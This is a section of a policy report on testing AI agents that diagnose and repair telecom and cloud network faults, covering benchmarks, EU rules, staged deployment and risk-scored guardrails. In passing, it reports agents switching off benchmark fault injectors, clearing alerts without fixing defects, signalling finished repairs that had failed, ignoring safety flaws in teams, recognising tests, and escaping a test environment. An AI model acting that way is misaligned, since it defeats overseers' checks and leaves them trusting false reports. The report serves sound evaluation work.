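*CTBench* (Yan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is the test closest to a telecom operator's daily work. It has 234 tasks, which 15 senior engineers prepared from real maintenance cases. In 126 of them, the agent has to find the cause of a fault, and in the other 108 it has to reconstruct the path that traffic takes. The agent types commands and receives responses recorded from equipment made by Huawei, Cisco and other manufacturers.

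| Who did the task | Root cause fully correct | Path fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 81.0% | 96.3% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 47.6% | 88.0% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 | 34.9% | 32.4% |
| Hermes Agent with Qwen3.7-Max | 25.4% | 40.7% |
| Hermes Agent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.5% | 26.9% |

The human experts took 40 to 60 minutes per task. Their lead over the agents is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers discarded any task on which its author and an independent expert could not agree. Most of the researchers work for Huawei, which sells network equipment, though low scores for agents would not obviously help the company.

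Some agents did especially badly when the evidence was indirect. On 19 tasks, the researchers compared a version in which a single permitted command revealed the fault with one in which the agent had to infer it. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, solved 74% of the direct versions and 37% of the indirect ones. Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent, solved 74% of both.

In 47 of the 60 cases where Codex found the right cause, it had not run all the checks that the experts considered necessary. The benchmark accepts only one set of checks per task, so Codex may have had other good evidence for some of those diagnoses. An engineer deciding whether to approve the proposal would still want to see that evidence first.

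Other tests give much higher scores. *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) reports that three agents averaged 0.93 out of 1 on real faults when the trouble ticket described the symptoms accurately. The test networks had at most 32 devices. Wang and colleagues also cite a system at Alibaba Cloud that found the faulty device in 95.5% of 357 incidents, although outsiders cannot examine the data. A vendor could truthfully advertise 95% or 48%, depending on the test, so a regulator would need to know how large the network was, what the agent was told and whether it had to name the cause.

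### From diagnosis to repair

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) also requires the agent to fix the fault. It runs real cloud applications on Kubernetes, injects faults into the software, its settings or the machines it runs on, and then checks whether the application has recovered. The benchmark has 90 problems. Each agent attempted every problem three times without disturbances and three times with random disturbances unrelated to the fault, such as brief network delays.

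| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis, quiet / disturbed | Successful repair, quiet / disturbed | Both, quiet / disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% / 62.6% | 75.6% / 76.3% | 60.7% / 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% / 59.3% | 63.7% / 61.9% | 53.3% / 45.9% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% / 51.5% | 78.5% / 61.1% | 54.8% / 39.6% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% / 38.1% | 40.4% / 41.9% | 27.4% / 26.7% |

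In the quiet system, Claude Code repaired 75.6% of the faults but both repaired and correctly diagnosed them in only 60.7% of runs. In about 15% of runs, therefore, it restored the service without correctly explaining the failure. Customers may not mind, but an operator that relied on the agent's explanation would give the regulator the wrong root cause in its final report, and the fault might come back.

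Clark and colleagues also found weaknesses in two older benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench. An agent could find the program injecting the faults and switch it off. In ITBench, a simple loop that kept restarting programs could pass 8 of 18 repair problems by clearing the alert without fixing the defect. SREGym hides the injection software and checks the state of the system itself.

Both agents scored much lower on 13 problems with less familiar faults, such as failing disks and self-sustaining overloads. Claude Code got both parts right in 61% of runs on problems from the older benchmarks and in 28% on the unfamiliar ones. Codex fell from 58% to 15%. The individual percentages are not very reliable, because the sample is small and Claude Code's 28% unexpectedly rose to 49% when the researchers added disturbances. Still, the drop for both agents is large enough to take seriously.

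SREGym presents one problem at a time. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead injects about 60 overlapping faults in an hour and wakes the agent every two minutes. The agent must group related symptoms from a stream of alerts, find their cause and repair it. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, nearly all of it for grouping alerts and locating faults. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active. A fixed table of scripted responses, with no language model, came second with 33.5.

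These repair rates are weak evidence of how agents would perform under an operator's normal conditions. The test deliberately used an extreme rate of 60 faults an hour, and the software removed each fault after 4 to 12 minutes whether or not the agent had fixed it. In one case, Claude Code found the right service but tried three ineffective remedies before making the correct rollback, two minutes before the software was due to remove the fault. The researchers also chose inexpensive models. When they injected only five faults and left them in place, one agent repaired half of them, compared with 0.6% in the full test.

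### Faults that do not exist

Most benchmarks contain a fault in every problem, so an agent never loses marks for assuming that something is broken. Tseng and colleagues included 72 healthy networks with tickets that reported imaginary faults. In the runs that produced an answer, Claude Code reported a fault 11% of the time, a general-purpose design called ReAct 16%, and a specialised troubleshooting agent called SADE 24%. The agents usually established that the complaint was wrong, but then kept looking until they found a harmless anomaly to blame.

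SADE has extra playbooks for diagnosing known types of fault, which may have given it more ways to find one. Its reasoning on these tickets was also the best supported of the three, so a well-argued diagnosis does not guarantee that the fault is real.

*Let AI Agents Translate Networks, Not Reason About Them* (Hè, 2026) reports a worse result for stronger models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 flagged a fault on almost all of the 40 healthy test networks. Giving them a tool that reasons over a formal, checkable model of the network cut false alarms to between a half and a third. The paper promotes that tool, calls its results preliminary and gives no exact false-alarm rate. Its networks were much larger than those of Tseng and colleagues, which might explain part of the difference.

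False alarms matter because most equipment is healthy most of the time. Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian monitored 611 mobile sites during the 2026 carnival season, and 606 of them needed no adjustment. An agent that wrongly found a fault in 11% of healthy cases would have proposed about 67 unnecessary changes at those 606 sites. RAN Guardian does a different job from the agents in these tests, so the estimate of 67 only illustrates the scale.

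### Can misleading data steer an agent?

A misleading ticket can cause an agent to misdiagnose a network, depending on how the ticket misleads. When a real fault existed, tickets that blamed the wrong device or cause made almost no difference to the agents that Tseng and colleagues tested, because the evidence in the network contradicted the ticket. Vague tickets had a larger effect. When a ticket about a healthy network contained no addresses or device names, the three agents together reported a fault that didn't exist in 47% of answered runs, and Claude Code did so in 74%.

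Misleading measurements are harder for an agent to dismiss, because it would use measurements to check a ticket. In SREGym, random disturbances lowered the rate of correct diagnosis for all four combinations of agent and model, by about ten percentage points for three of them. Clark and colleagues saw agents seize on the first plausible anomaly. Some agents found evidence of the real cause but disregarded it because it didn't fit the disturbance they were investigating.

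Nobody in these tests tried to deceive the agent. The disturbances were random, and the tickets imitated honest mistakes. Someone who deliberately falsified an operator's measurements would presumably mislead the agent at least as effectively as random disturbances did, so the operator has good reason to protect the data an agent reads as carefully as the commands it sends. The operator could also require confirmation from a second, independent source before the agent makes a change.

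### The same fault on another night

An average success rate doesn't show how consistent an agent is. Claude Code's 60.7% in SREGym could mean that it always solved the same 61% of problems, or that it had a 61% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. In the second case, its chance of solving a given problem three times in a row would be only 22%. An operator can restrict the first kind of agent to the faults it handles well, but with the second kind, a successful rehearsal would be little help in predicting the next attempt.

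There is little published evidence on how much an agent's performance varies when it repeats the same task. Tseng and colleagues ran every scenario three times with each agent. In 8% of scenario-agent combinations, the score changed between runs by at least half of the full mark, roughly the difference between a right and a wrong diagnosis. Yan and colleagues gave each agent one attempt per task, so their error margins measure variation between tasks but not between an agent's attempts at the same task. A regulator could ask for the share of faults that an agent handled correctly in all of, say, ten attempts.

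### Harm from a wrong repair

Tian and colleagues measured how much user traffic suffered errors or delays with each agent, and compared it with a run in which nobody intervened. In 6 of the 18 combinations of agent and model, users were worse off with the agent. Results ranged from 50% more degraded traffic than with no agent to 23% less. The scripted responses also increased degraded traffic, by 11%.

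These results are partly due to chance. One agent, ORBIT, never changed anything in the system, yet traffic in its runs was up to 7% better than in the comparison run. Another made only five changes in three runs and appeared to increase the degradation by 24%. Small differences in this measure are therefore not evidence of an agent's effect, and even a large difference is weak evidence without repeated runs.

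According to records of what the agents changed, between 22% and 35% of ReAct's actions, depending on the model, fell outside the part of the system that the incident affected. Most other agents did better, and several made no changes there. No agent attempted any of the three forbidden operations, which included deleting the whole test environment. With the Kimi K2.5 model, ReAct directed 44 of its 46 actions at faults that it never repaired. A rule confining agents to the affected equipment would have blocked the actions outside it but allowed most of those 44.

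The ability to undo a change seems to help agents repair faults. Stratus, which reverses a failed repair and tries again, had the highest repair rate in SREGym's tests without added disturbances, even though its diagnoses were not the best. It lost that advantage in the tests with disturbances, perhaps because an unrelated delay can make a good repair look like a failure.

### Ten thousand changes

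None of these benchmarks measures how often a single change by an agent causes an outage. Wang and colleagues found that 0.7% of GPT-5's tool calls failed, but most of those were badly formed requests that did no harm. Suppose that one change in 1,000 causes an outage like the one at 02:10, and that the errors are independent. If *p* is the chance that a change causes an outage and *n* is the number of changes, the chance of at least one outage is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

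| Changes | Expected outages | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63.2% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

A trial of 100 changes would therefore probably go perfectly, and the operator would learn very little about the next 10,000.

Without rollback, ten outages of 75 minutes each in 10,000 changes add up to 750 minutes. If automatic rollback ends nine of them after two minutes and fails once, the total falls by 88%, to 9 × 2 + 75 = 93 minutes. But rollback that works nine times out of ten still leaves an average of one long outage per 10,000 changes, and a 63% chance of at least one. Also reducing the agent's error rate to one in 10,000 would lower that chance to 9.5%.

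Rollback helps much less if it fails in the worst cases, as it may after a routing error. Suppose rollback can't end one of the ten outages, and that outage lasts 12 hours, as AT&T's did. Total outage time is then 738 minutes with rollback and 1,395 without, a reduction of only 47%, and the long outage accounts for 720 of the 738 minutes. An operator would gain more from a tested recovery plan for that outage than from faster rollback of the other nine.

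Real errors are also unlikely to be independent. An agent that misreads one type of router will misread it at every site that has one. The average number of outages might stay the same, but they could all happen on the same night, when the engineers can deal with only one or two.

### When the agent says it has finished

An agent that fails to repair a fault does more harm if it reports the repair as finished than if it calls an engineer. None of these benchmarks reports how often each happens, but the SREGym figures allow a rough estimate. In SREGym, an agent signals when it has finished its repair, and the software stops it after 30 minutes if it has not. Codex failed to repair the fault in 36.3% of its runs in the quiet system. Its runs averaged 376 seconds, with each timed-out run counted as 1,800 seconds, so at most 21% can have timed out. In at least 15% of runs, Codex apparently signaled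 that it had finished when the fault was still there.

Researchers also differ in how they treat runs that end without an answer. Tseng and colleagues report them separately. On healthy networks, Claude Code used up its allowance without reaching a conclusion in 8% of runs with the standard tickets, and in 49% when the tickets had no identifying details. *SADE* (2026) compares three agents only on the 523 NIKA incidents that all three completed. This makes the comparison fair, but an operator would also want to know about the incidents that at least one agent did not complete.

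A benchmark could easily score an agent's ability to judge its own repairs by having it report after each one whether the service had recovered, then comparing that report with the measurements. In live operation, the operator should use a separate monitoring system to determine when an incident is over.

### Teams of agents check less

Some operators divide the work among several agents, as Deutsche Telekom does in RAN Guardian. This can create a new problem if no agent checks the whole.

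*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. The team consisted of a manager and eight programmers. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the strongest of the five models, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 points or less with the remaining two.

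The researchers attribute this mainly to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data and notice that it missed patients. When they did notice, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents.

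The explanation held up less well in a second task, which involved a program that recommends news articles without spreading misinformation. Teams again did worse than single agents, but the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and was consistently linked to the agents' checking in only one model. An operator therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on different work.

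Several obvious remedies did not reliably help, including a group chat, having agents review one another's work, telling every agent that it was responsible for safety, and requiring agents to pass concerns to the manager. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote safety requirements for the whole system, and one agent became the safety lead, with the power to change any part of the program. The safety lead alone often helped, but not with every model.

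All the models were Anthropic's, and none of the tasks involved a network. The tasks were also designed to make safety and cost conflict, whereas a routing repair usually serves both. The finding about checking still seems relevant. A transport agent might confirm that its link has stopped losing packets, while a voice agent sees calls failing and treats the cause as outside its task.

An operator that copied this remedy would have to give the safety lead permission to change everything, and operators should avoid giving any agent such broad permissions. The operator could instead allow the lead only to read end-to-end measurements and to stop or reverse other agents' changes. This would be safer if the lead made a mistake, but Srinivasan and colleagues did not test it.

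### What a simulated network leaves out

Researchers can inject only faults they have thought of. Tian and colleagues based their mix of faults on a record of one cloud provider's serious incidents in 2020 and 2021, which they call the best public record they know of. Rare faults hardly appear in such a record, and operators have no script for them. The fall in scores on SREGym's unfamiliar problems suggests that agents also handle rare faults worst.

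Test networks are also much simpler than real ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that software cannot faithfully reproduce problems that appear only at very high speeds or on specialised hardware. CTBench uses recorded responses from real equipment, so the agent's actions cannot change them. Neither approach would reproduce the flood of reconnecting phones that prolonged AT&T's outage. SREGym does include overloads that continue after their trigger has gone, but no agent identified both conditions that combined to cause them.

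The results also date quickly. GPT-5.5 is the strongest OpenAI model in CTBench, and better ones were available by December 2026. Newer models would probably score higher on diagnosis, but it is less certain that they would raise fewer false alarms, given what Hè found with GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8. A model may also behave differently if it can tell it is being tested.

During a real outage, engineers may be answering calls from customers and managers while several agents propose changes, and some measurements may be missing because the network that carries them has failed. None of these benchmarks includes an engineer who has to approve or reject an agent's proposals, so they cannot show how many bad repairs requiring approval would stop.

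## Testing before an agent is given control

In the invented case, EU law does not yet require anyone outside the operator to test the repair agent before it can change live routers. The operator must do some testing itself, at least for its cloud service, but the rules do not specify how much of the agent's work those tests must cover.

### What counts as a "change"

The annex to Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 requires change management for releases, modifications and emergency changes of any software or hardware in operation, and for changes to the configuration. The operator must document each change and, based on its risk assessment, test it and assess its potential impact before implementing it.

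An agent brings at least three kinds of change: the operator installs the agent once, the agent then alters the network's configuration perhaps thousands of times, and the model provider occasionally replaces the model. Testing only the installation would be cheapest, but it would leave every later routing change by the agent untested.

The wording seems to cover all three. A new routing cost is a change to the configuration, so the duty applies to each action the agent takes. An engineer needn't test every action by hand, because the operator may match the test to the risk. Software could check a small adjustment against fixed limits, and simulate a routing change before the agent makes it. If nothing checked the 02:10 command before it reached the router, the operator would need a risk assessment that explains why.

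Replacing a hosted model is harder to test in advance because the provider decides when it happens. An operator can treat each move to a newer version as a separate change and test it first only if its current model version is fixed.

The annex also has an exception for emergencies. If an emergency prevents the operator from following its normal procedure, the operator must document the result and explain why. A link that is losing some packets leaves time for an automatic check, so repairing it shouldn't count as an emergency. Because a repair agent deals with faults every night, an operator might call all of its actions emergencies, and the exception would then replace the normal procedure.

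A separate clause covers security testing. The operator decides which tests it needs, their scope and their frequency, but it must follow a documented method, record the results and deal with critical findings. It could therefore test whether an outsider can take over the agent without ever testing whether the agent picks the right router. The annex is stricter about recovery and requires operators to test their incident response procedures, continuity plans and ability to restore from backups. A supervisor could therefore more easily criticise the operator for failing to rehearse recovery than for failing to examine the agent. None of these clauses binds the mobile network, which the regulation does not cover.

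### Tests under the other laws

| Law | Object of the test | Who tests | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 annex, for the cloud service | Changes, and the components the operator considers relevant to security | Operator | Before a change, and at intervals the operator sets |
| DORA | Systems behind a bank's critical or important functions | Bank, using independent testers | At least yearly, with simulated attacks every three years for selected firms |
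| Cyber Resilience Act | Security of the product | Vendor, or an outside assessor in some cases | Before sale, from December 2027 |
| AI Act, if the agent were high-risk | Performance for the intended purpose | Vendor | Before sale, from December 2027, and after a substantial modification |

DORA has the most demanding testing programme, but it tests the bank's resilience rather than the agent. A bank might simulate the loss of its cloud service and learn that it can cope, without learning anything about the agent that could cause the loss. One of DORA's rules would still be worth copying. The European Union's *RTS on ICT risk management framework* (2024), which sets detailed rules under DORA, requires the people who approve a change to be independent of those who request it and carry it out. Under this rule, a bank running its own network agent could not let the agent approve its own changes.

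Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the assessment of a network management system covers the system's defences and how its vendor handles vulnerabilities. An agent could pass this assessment and still misread an optical fault.

The AI Act comes closest to requiring a test of whether an agent is good at its job. The vendor of a high-risk system must define metrics and probability thresholds that suit the system's purpose, then test the system against them. The Act doesn't set the thresholds, and for AI in critical infrastructure the vendor carries out the conformity assessment itself. The Act would therefore not require an outside body to approve the repair agent, even if courts took the broader view of "safety component".

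Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the Act tacitly assumes a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use and fairly stable risks afterwards, and that neither is true of an agent that gains new tools and memories. They consider the Act's measures of performance (accuracy, consistency and robustness) poorly suited to agents.

American state laws on frontier AI address severe risks from a developer's most capable models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028. A developer could pass every audit even if its model makes errors on a particular operator's network, such as confusing two router names.

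### What the cyber agencies advise

The most specific advice on introducing agents comes from government cyber agencies, and none of it is binding. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance from the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access.

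The agencies probably mean the low-risk rule as a starting point, though read literally it rules out an agent that reroutes traffic between data centres on its own. They recommend starting with clearly defined low-risk tasks and widening access in phases, and their guidance also contains controls for riskier work. These include human approval before actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse, such as system resets. The operator or designer, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The agencies don't say when an operator may move beyond low-risk tasks.

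The agencies recommend that operators test an agent at different levels of autonomy and with different tools and models, and keep testing after deployment. They also recommend checking how the agent reached its goal. Measuring uptime alone would not reveal the problem in their example, in which an agent told to maximise uptime disables security updates to avoid reboots.

The agencies consider reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible" because test results can change with small differences in wording and scenarios only partly capture real conditions. They advise operators to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritize reversibility and containment over efficiency.

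CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which eight other agencies co-signed in December 2025, covers equipment that controls physical processes. In a data centre, this means cooling and power. The guidance applies to routers only by analogy. According to the guidance, language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology settings.

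It also sets out three stages of testing. Operators begin on dedicated test equipment, where crude simulations allow quick repetition, then move to realistic systems outside production with real hardware attached, and only then test on the live system. Operators should define thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation or to staff, and should compare the expected number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Vendors should tell customers if they find signs that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, a provision more direct than anything in NIS2's list of contract terms.

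These documents could gain some legal weight in Europe. Article 21 of NIS2 requires operators to take account of the state of the art, and the German and Dutch cyber agencies co-signed the December guidance. A supervisor in either country could reasonably ask an operator why it skipped a step that the country's own cyber agency recommends.

### From old faults to live control

An operator can combine this advice with ordinary change management and give the agent control in small steps.

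One test is to replay past faults. The agent receives the alarm from an old incident, and its tools return the logs and counters recorded at the time. Engineers compare its diagnosis and proposed change with what they eventually found. The set should include cases in which nothing was wrong, and the agent should attempt each case several times. *READY or Not* (2026), a framework for approving business agents, likewise treats ability as a starting point and adds checks on reliability, human oversight and cost. Replays are easy to repeat, but the old logs can't show how the system would have responded to the agent's actions.

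A digital twin, a software copy of the network, can react to the agent's changes. The agent makes its change there, and the operator checks what happens to traffic everywhere, including on links the agent never looked at. Even a simple twin containing only the routing map, link capacities and typical traffic would have shown users losing their path in the 02:10 error. The twin must have no connection through which the agent could reach the live network. This risk is real, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

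The next stage is advice-only operation, in which the agent reads the live network and proposes changes, but engineers decide whether to make them. This is the first test on faults that nobody chose in advance. It takes a long time to show that serious errors are rare. If the agent makes *n* independent proposals and none is dangerous, the operator can be 95% confident that the true rate of dangerous proposals is below about 3/*n*. After 300 clean proposals, the rate could still be 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean proposals. At 20 proposals a day, that takes 150 days, and if each takes ten minutes to check, 500 hours of an engineer's time.

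Rollback has to work before the agent makes its first live change. Many routers can apply a configuration provisionally and automatically restore the old one unless they receive confirmation within a few minutes. This works even if the faulty change has cut the router off from the operator's control centre. Automatic rollback could have ended the 02:10 outage in minutes if the confirmation had depended on separate measurements of service and not on the agent's assessment of its own repair. However, it restores only the configuration, so it would not stop a flood of reconnecting phones like the one that prolonged AT&T's outage.

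The agent then gets limited live control, which means it can take only a short list of permitted actions. Rakuten Mobile's energy-saving system works this way, although it doesn't use a language model to decide. According to Soldani and colleagues, its only actions are switching a 4G cell from four transmitting antennas to two and locking or unlocking a 5G cell. A routing agent might start with one link whose loss would disconnect nobody, and only while engineers are at work.

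The operator can widen the agent's authority by one kind of action or one region at a time. Rogers' risk algorithm shows the danger of counting success at one task as evidence about the next. Success in one location may not carry over to another either. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an Anthropic agent running an office vending machine that did much better at the company's own offices in a second trial, but the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters. An agent that moves to a new part of the network should therefore go back to giving advice for a while, and one that makes a serious mistake should lose authority until the operator understands why.

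### Checking each decision by its risk

Once an agent has live control, the operator must still decide which of its actions to examine more closely. *Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks* (Sharma, 2026) proposes software that intercepts every decision before it reaches the network. Sharma works for Ericsson, which sells network equipment.

The software first scores the decision on six points: how much of the network it affects (1 to 4), what kind of action it is (0 to 4), how important the affected service is (1 to 4), how autonomous the agent is (0 to 2), how hard the action is to reverse (0 to 2), and whether recent decisions form a worrying pattern (0 to 2). Such patterns include an agent that keeps reversing its own changes and several agents adjusting the same equipment at once. Service and pattern count one and a half times:

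*S* = scope + action + 1.5 × service + autonomy + reversibility + 1.5 × pattern

The maximum is 21. Actions that only read data skip the calculation and count as low risk. The software looks up each action's type itself, so an agent can't pass off a change as read-only.

| Score | Level | Check before the action goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Low | None, but the software logs the decision |
| 5–8 | Medium | The action must respect the operator's permitted values, rate limits and fixed rules |
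| 9–12 | High | One independent validator must agree |
| 13 or more | Critical | Two of three validators must agree, or all three if an emergency service is affected |

A validator can be another AI model or a set of rules, as long as it differs from the agent in design, training data or method. Its output is "agree", "disagree" or "uncertain". The software then checks whether the action contradicts another pending decision about the same equipment, and records the outcome.

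In Sharma's worked example, an energy-saving program tries to switch off a cell that has no traffic but provides the only emergency coverage in its area. The decision scores 1 + 3 + 6 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 13, so three validators check it. One approves it because the cell is idle, the other two reject it, and the cell stays on.

The shutdown in the example was only narrowly prevented, because its score of 13 is the lowest that counts as critical. If the operator had rated the shutdown as immediately reversible, it would have scored 12 and a single validator would have decided. If that had been the first validator, the area would have lost its emergency coverage.

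The 02:10 change would probably have passed. An autonomous agent (2) made a configuration change (1) to one router (1), with no suspicious pattern, and the change could in principle be reversed at once. In a network that doesn't separate its services into virtual slices, the default score for service is 2. The total is 1 + 1 + 3 + 2 = 7, or medium, so the software would only check the command against fixed limits. A permitted cost on the wrong router meets those limits unless the operator has added a rule that the router must match the alarm. If no limits exist for the setting, the action passes automatically. Classifying the link as carrying emergency calls would raise the score to 10 and bring in one validator.

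Sharma presents a design and states that nobody has yet evaluated it on live traffic. The design is also inconsistent about what happens when no validator is available. In one place it sends high-risk decisions to staff, and in another it falls back to the medium-level check. An operator should send them to staff, since otherwise control over the riskiest actions would loosen whenever a validator failed. Matching the check to the consequences is still a sound idea, and the arithmetic makes an operator's assumptions visible. Sharma sensibly recommends running the software in a logging-only mode first, to see how it would have sorted real decisions.

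### When the model recognises the test

All of these tests assume that an agent that behaves one way in testing will behave the same way in service. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour when evaluated. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites studies in which the most capable models often recognised that they were being tested.

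Recognising a test doesn't always change the result. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that controlled simulated robots. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of runs where its reasoning showed suspicion of a test and in 39% of its other runs. Two other models differed in the same direction. But the researchers found no systematic effect on outcomes, and in one run a model reasoned that refusing might be the right answer to the test, then carried out the instruction. Artificial tests can also make a model look worse. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* cites an audit of Google's Gemini agents in which more realistic settings and fewer nudges to misbehave cut measured sabotage to almost nothing.

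Models are less likely to recognise a test when its material is realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that models showed signs of believing they were being tested roughly 100 to 1,000 times as often in traditional alignment tests as in real use. When the researchers replayed real conversations, the rate stayed within 2.6 times that of real use. This is a reason for operators to replay faults from their own systems rather than invent them. An operator could also check whether a model can tell tests from real use with the method of *EvalDetectBench* (2026), in which the model is given records of both and has to identify which is which. If the model can easily tell the digital twin from the live network, good results on the twin deserve less trust.

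An agent may behave differently when it detects signs of a test. Limiting it to giving advice largely avoids this problem because the faults it handles are real. It may still detect that its changes wait for approval, so its first weeks of live control are also a test. Test detection is a bigger worry for deliberate misbehaviour than for misdiagnosis, because a model that detects signs of a test may be more cautious but probably won't become much better at telling apart two similar router names.

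Monitoring the agent in service is another safeguard. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended live monitoring, alerts for unusual behaviour and a means of halting agents. Companies now often use a second language model to monitor the agent's actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report from tests at Britain's AI Security Institute that many of the properties this method relies on are weakening in new models, some faster than they had expected. A network operator is better placed than most because it can monitor the commands that reach its routers and the service its customers receive, without relying on the agent's explanation of its actions.

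### Compulsory approval or self-assessment

A government could go further and require a regulator or accredited assessor to approve an agent before it gains write access. The best argument for this is the record of operators that checked themselves. Rogers' algorithm removed scrutiny that might have caught the error, and AT&T's staff skipped a peer review that company rules required. Customers suffer much of the harm from such failures, so operators have too little reason to test as thoroughly as the public would want.

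Cost is the most obvious objection. The 500 hours of checking in the earlier example would be a small expense for Deutsche Telekom but a serious one for a regional data-centre company. Assessors are scarce too. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), testers of frontier models said they were getting far less time before releases while computing costs soared. A regulator could limit the burden by exempting agents that only read or advise, and vendors could share the results of general tests. Each operator would still have to test the agent on its own network.

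Delay also has a drawback, because an agent waiting for approval can't repair anything. Soldani (2026), in *Operator-Controlled 6G*, argues that future networks will produce more events and configuration decisions than any team can process by hand, and would have people handle only policy and exceptions. This forecast may prove right for 6G, but it comes from an operator that is promoting this way of working. In the meantime, an agent that advises gives customers much of the benefit. If full control would spare them ten minutes of outage a month, waiting five months would mean 50 more minutes of outage, less than the single outage at 02:10.

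Frequent model updates are a more serious difficulty. If approval takes five months and the provider replaces the model every four, the operator will never run an approved version. The EU's certification scheme for security products offers a partial solution. Its rules, which the European Union (2025) amended last December, define a "major change" as one to the certified product or its environment that may adversely affect the assurance behind the certificate. For agents, this would mean replaying old faults after every update and repeating the longer trials only if the agent's answers had become worse or it had gained new powers. The operator should rely on its own test results rather than the provider's version number, since a small update may alter behaviour the operator depends on. Limits built into the agent's tools need no new approval, because they don't depend on the model.

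Critics could also object that a regulator would be approving an agent based on its performance in an inaccurate digital twin. The agencies recommend realistic test systems but set no standard for how closely they must match the real one. An operator can check the match by replaying past outages in the twin. If the twin doesn't reproduce a known overload, its results are not evidence about overloads, though it may still correctly predict where traffic will go. The operator can also compare the twin's forecast with what happened after each live change.

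Requiring prior approval of every agent looks hard to justify. An assessor would examine one version on a simulated network, and the certificate might remain valid after the conditions it described had changed. Leaving everything to the operator is no better, because the annex gives it so much freedom to choose its own tests. A more workable rule would make the staged sequence compulsory for agents that can change routing or other systems that many services share. Someone independent of the team that runs the agent would sign off each stage, as DORA requires for a bank's changes, and the regulator could inspect the records and suspend the agent's write access. Nobody has compared these arrangements in practice, so the case for this rule rests on the outage reports and the known limits of tests.

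The Commission could write such a rule for cloud services and data centres by amending the 2024 regulation. It could also extend the rule to telecom networks, because Article 21 of NIS2 allows it to set technical requirements for operators that the regulation does not currently cover. Until it does, an operator could be required to test an agent before giving it control of its cloud service, but not before giving the same agent control of its mobile network.

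## How much control agents have, and how few suppliers they depend on

Nobody publishes how many agents can already change live networks, though that number would help supervisors decide which agents need testing. Industry surveys collect a related measure, how autonomous companies consider their networks to be, and most use the TM Forum's scale from 0 to 5.

### Self-rated autonomy

Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* reports that 21% of respondents in the TM Forum's latest benchmark put their company at Level 3 or above overall, compared with 19% a year earlier. The IBM Institute for Business Value's *Navigating autonomous networks* is based on a survey of executives by IBM and the TM Forum. The chipmaker Nvidia published its own results in *Survey Reveals AI Advances in Telecom*, and the Indian IT company TCS worked with the research firm Heavy Reading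 on *How autonomous operations can redefine CSP transformation*.

| Survey | Who answered | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TM Forum benchmark | 125 people at 80 companies | Published March 2026 | 21% at Level 3 or above |
| IBM and TM Forum | 200 telecom executives in six countries | 2025 | 28% at Level 3 or above, including 6% at Level 4; average level 1.9 |
| NVIDIA | Just over 1,000 people across the industry | Late 2025 | 88% at Levels 1 to 3 |
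| TCS and Heavy Reading | 107 operators | 2025 | 48% had taken a formal maturity assessment |

The rise from 19% to 21% is weak evidence of progress, because two percentage points in a group of 125 is only two or three people. The benchmark also had more respondents than companies, so an operator with three respondents may have been counted three times.

The surveys' results also differ. In IBM's sample, 38% of companies were at Level 0 or 1, while Fierce Network cites a study by the consultancy Accenture that found 79% at those levels. The gap is too large to be chance, so the studies must have covered different kinds of companies or rated them differently. Bain's *Accelerating autonomous networks* reports that 20% of surveyed operators claim Level 4 or 5 in selected parts of their networks. This is consistent with IBM's 6%, since a company can reach Level 4 in energy saving and stay at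 Level 2 everywhere else.

Most of these ratings are companies' assessments of themselves. Bain's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks* describes the TM Forum's rating tool as a self-assessment, and the TM Forum has concluded that the tool is too subjective and high-level, according to Fierce Network. The TM Forum is working on improvements.

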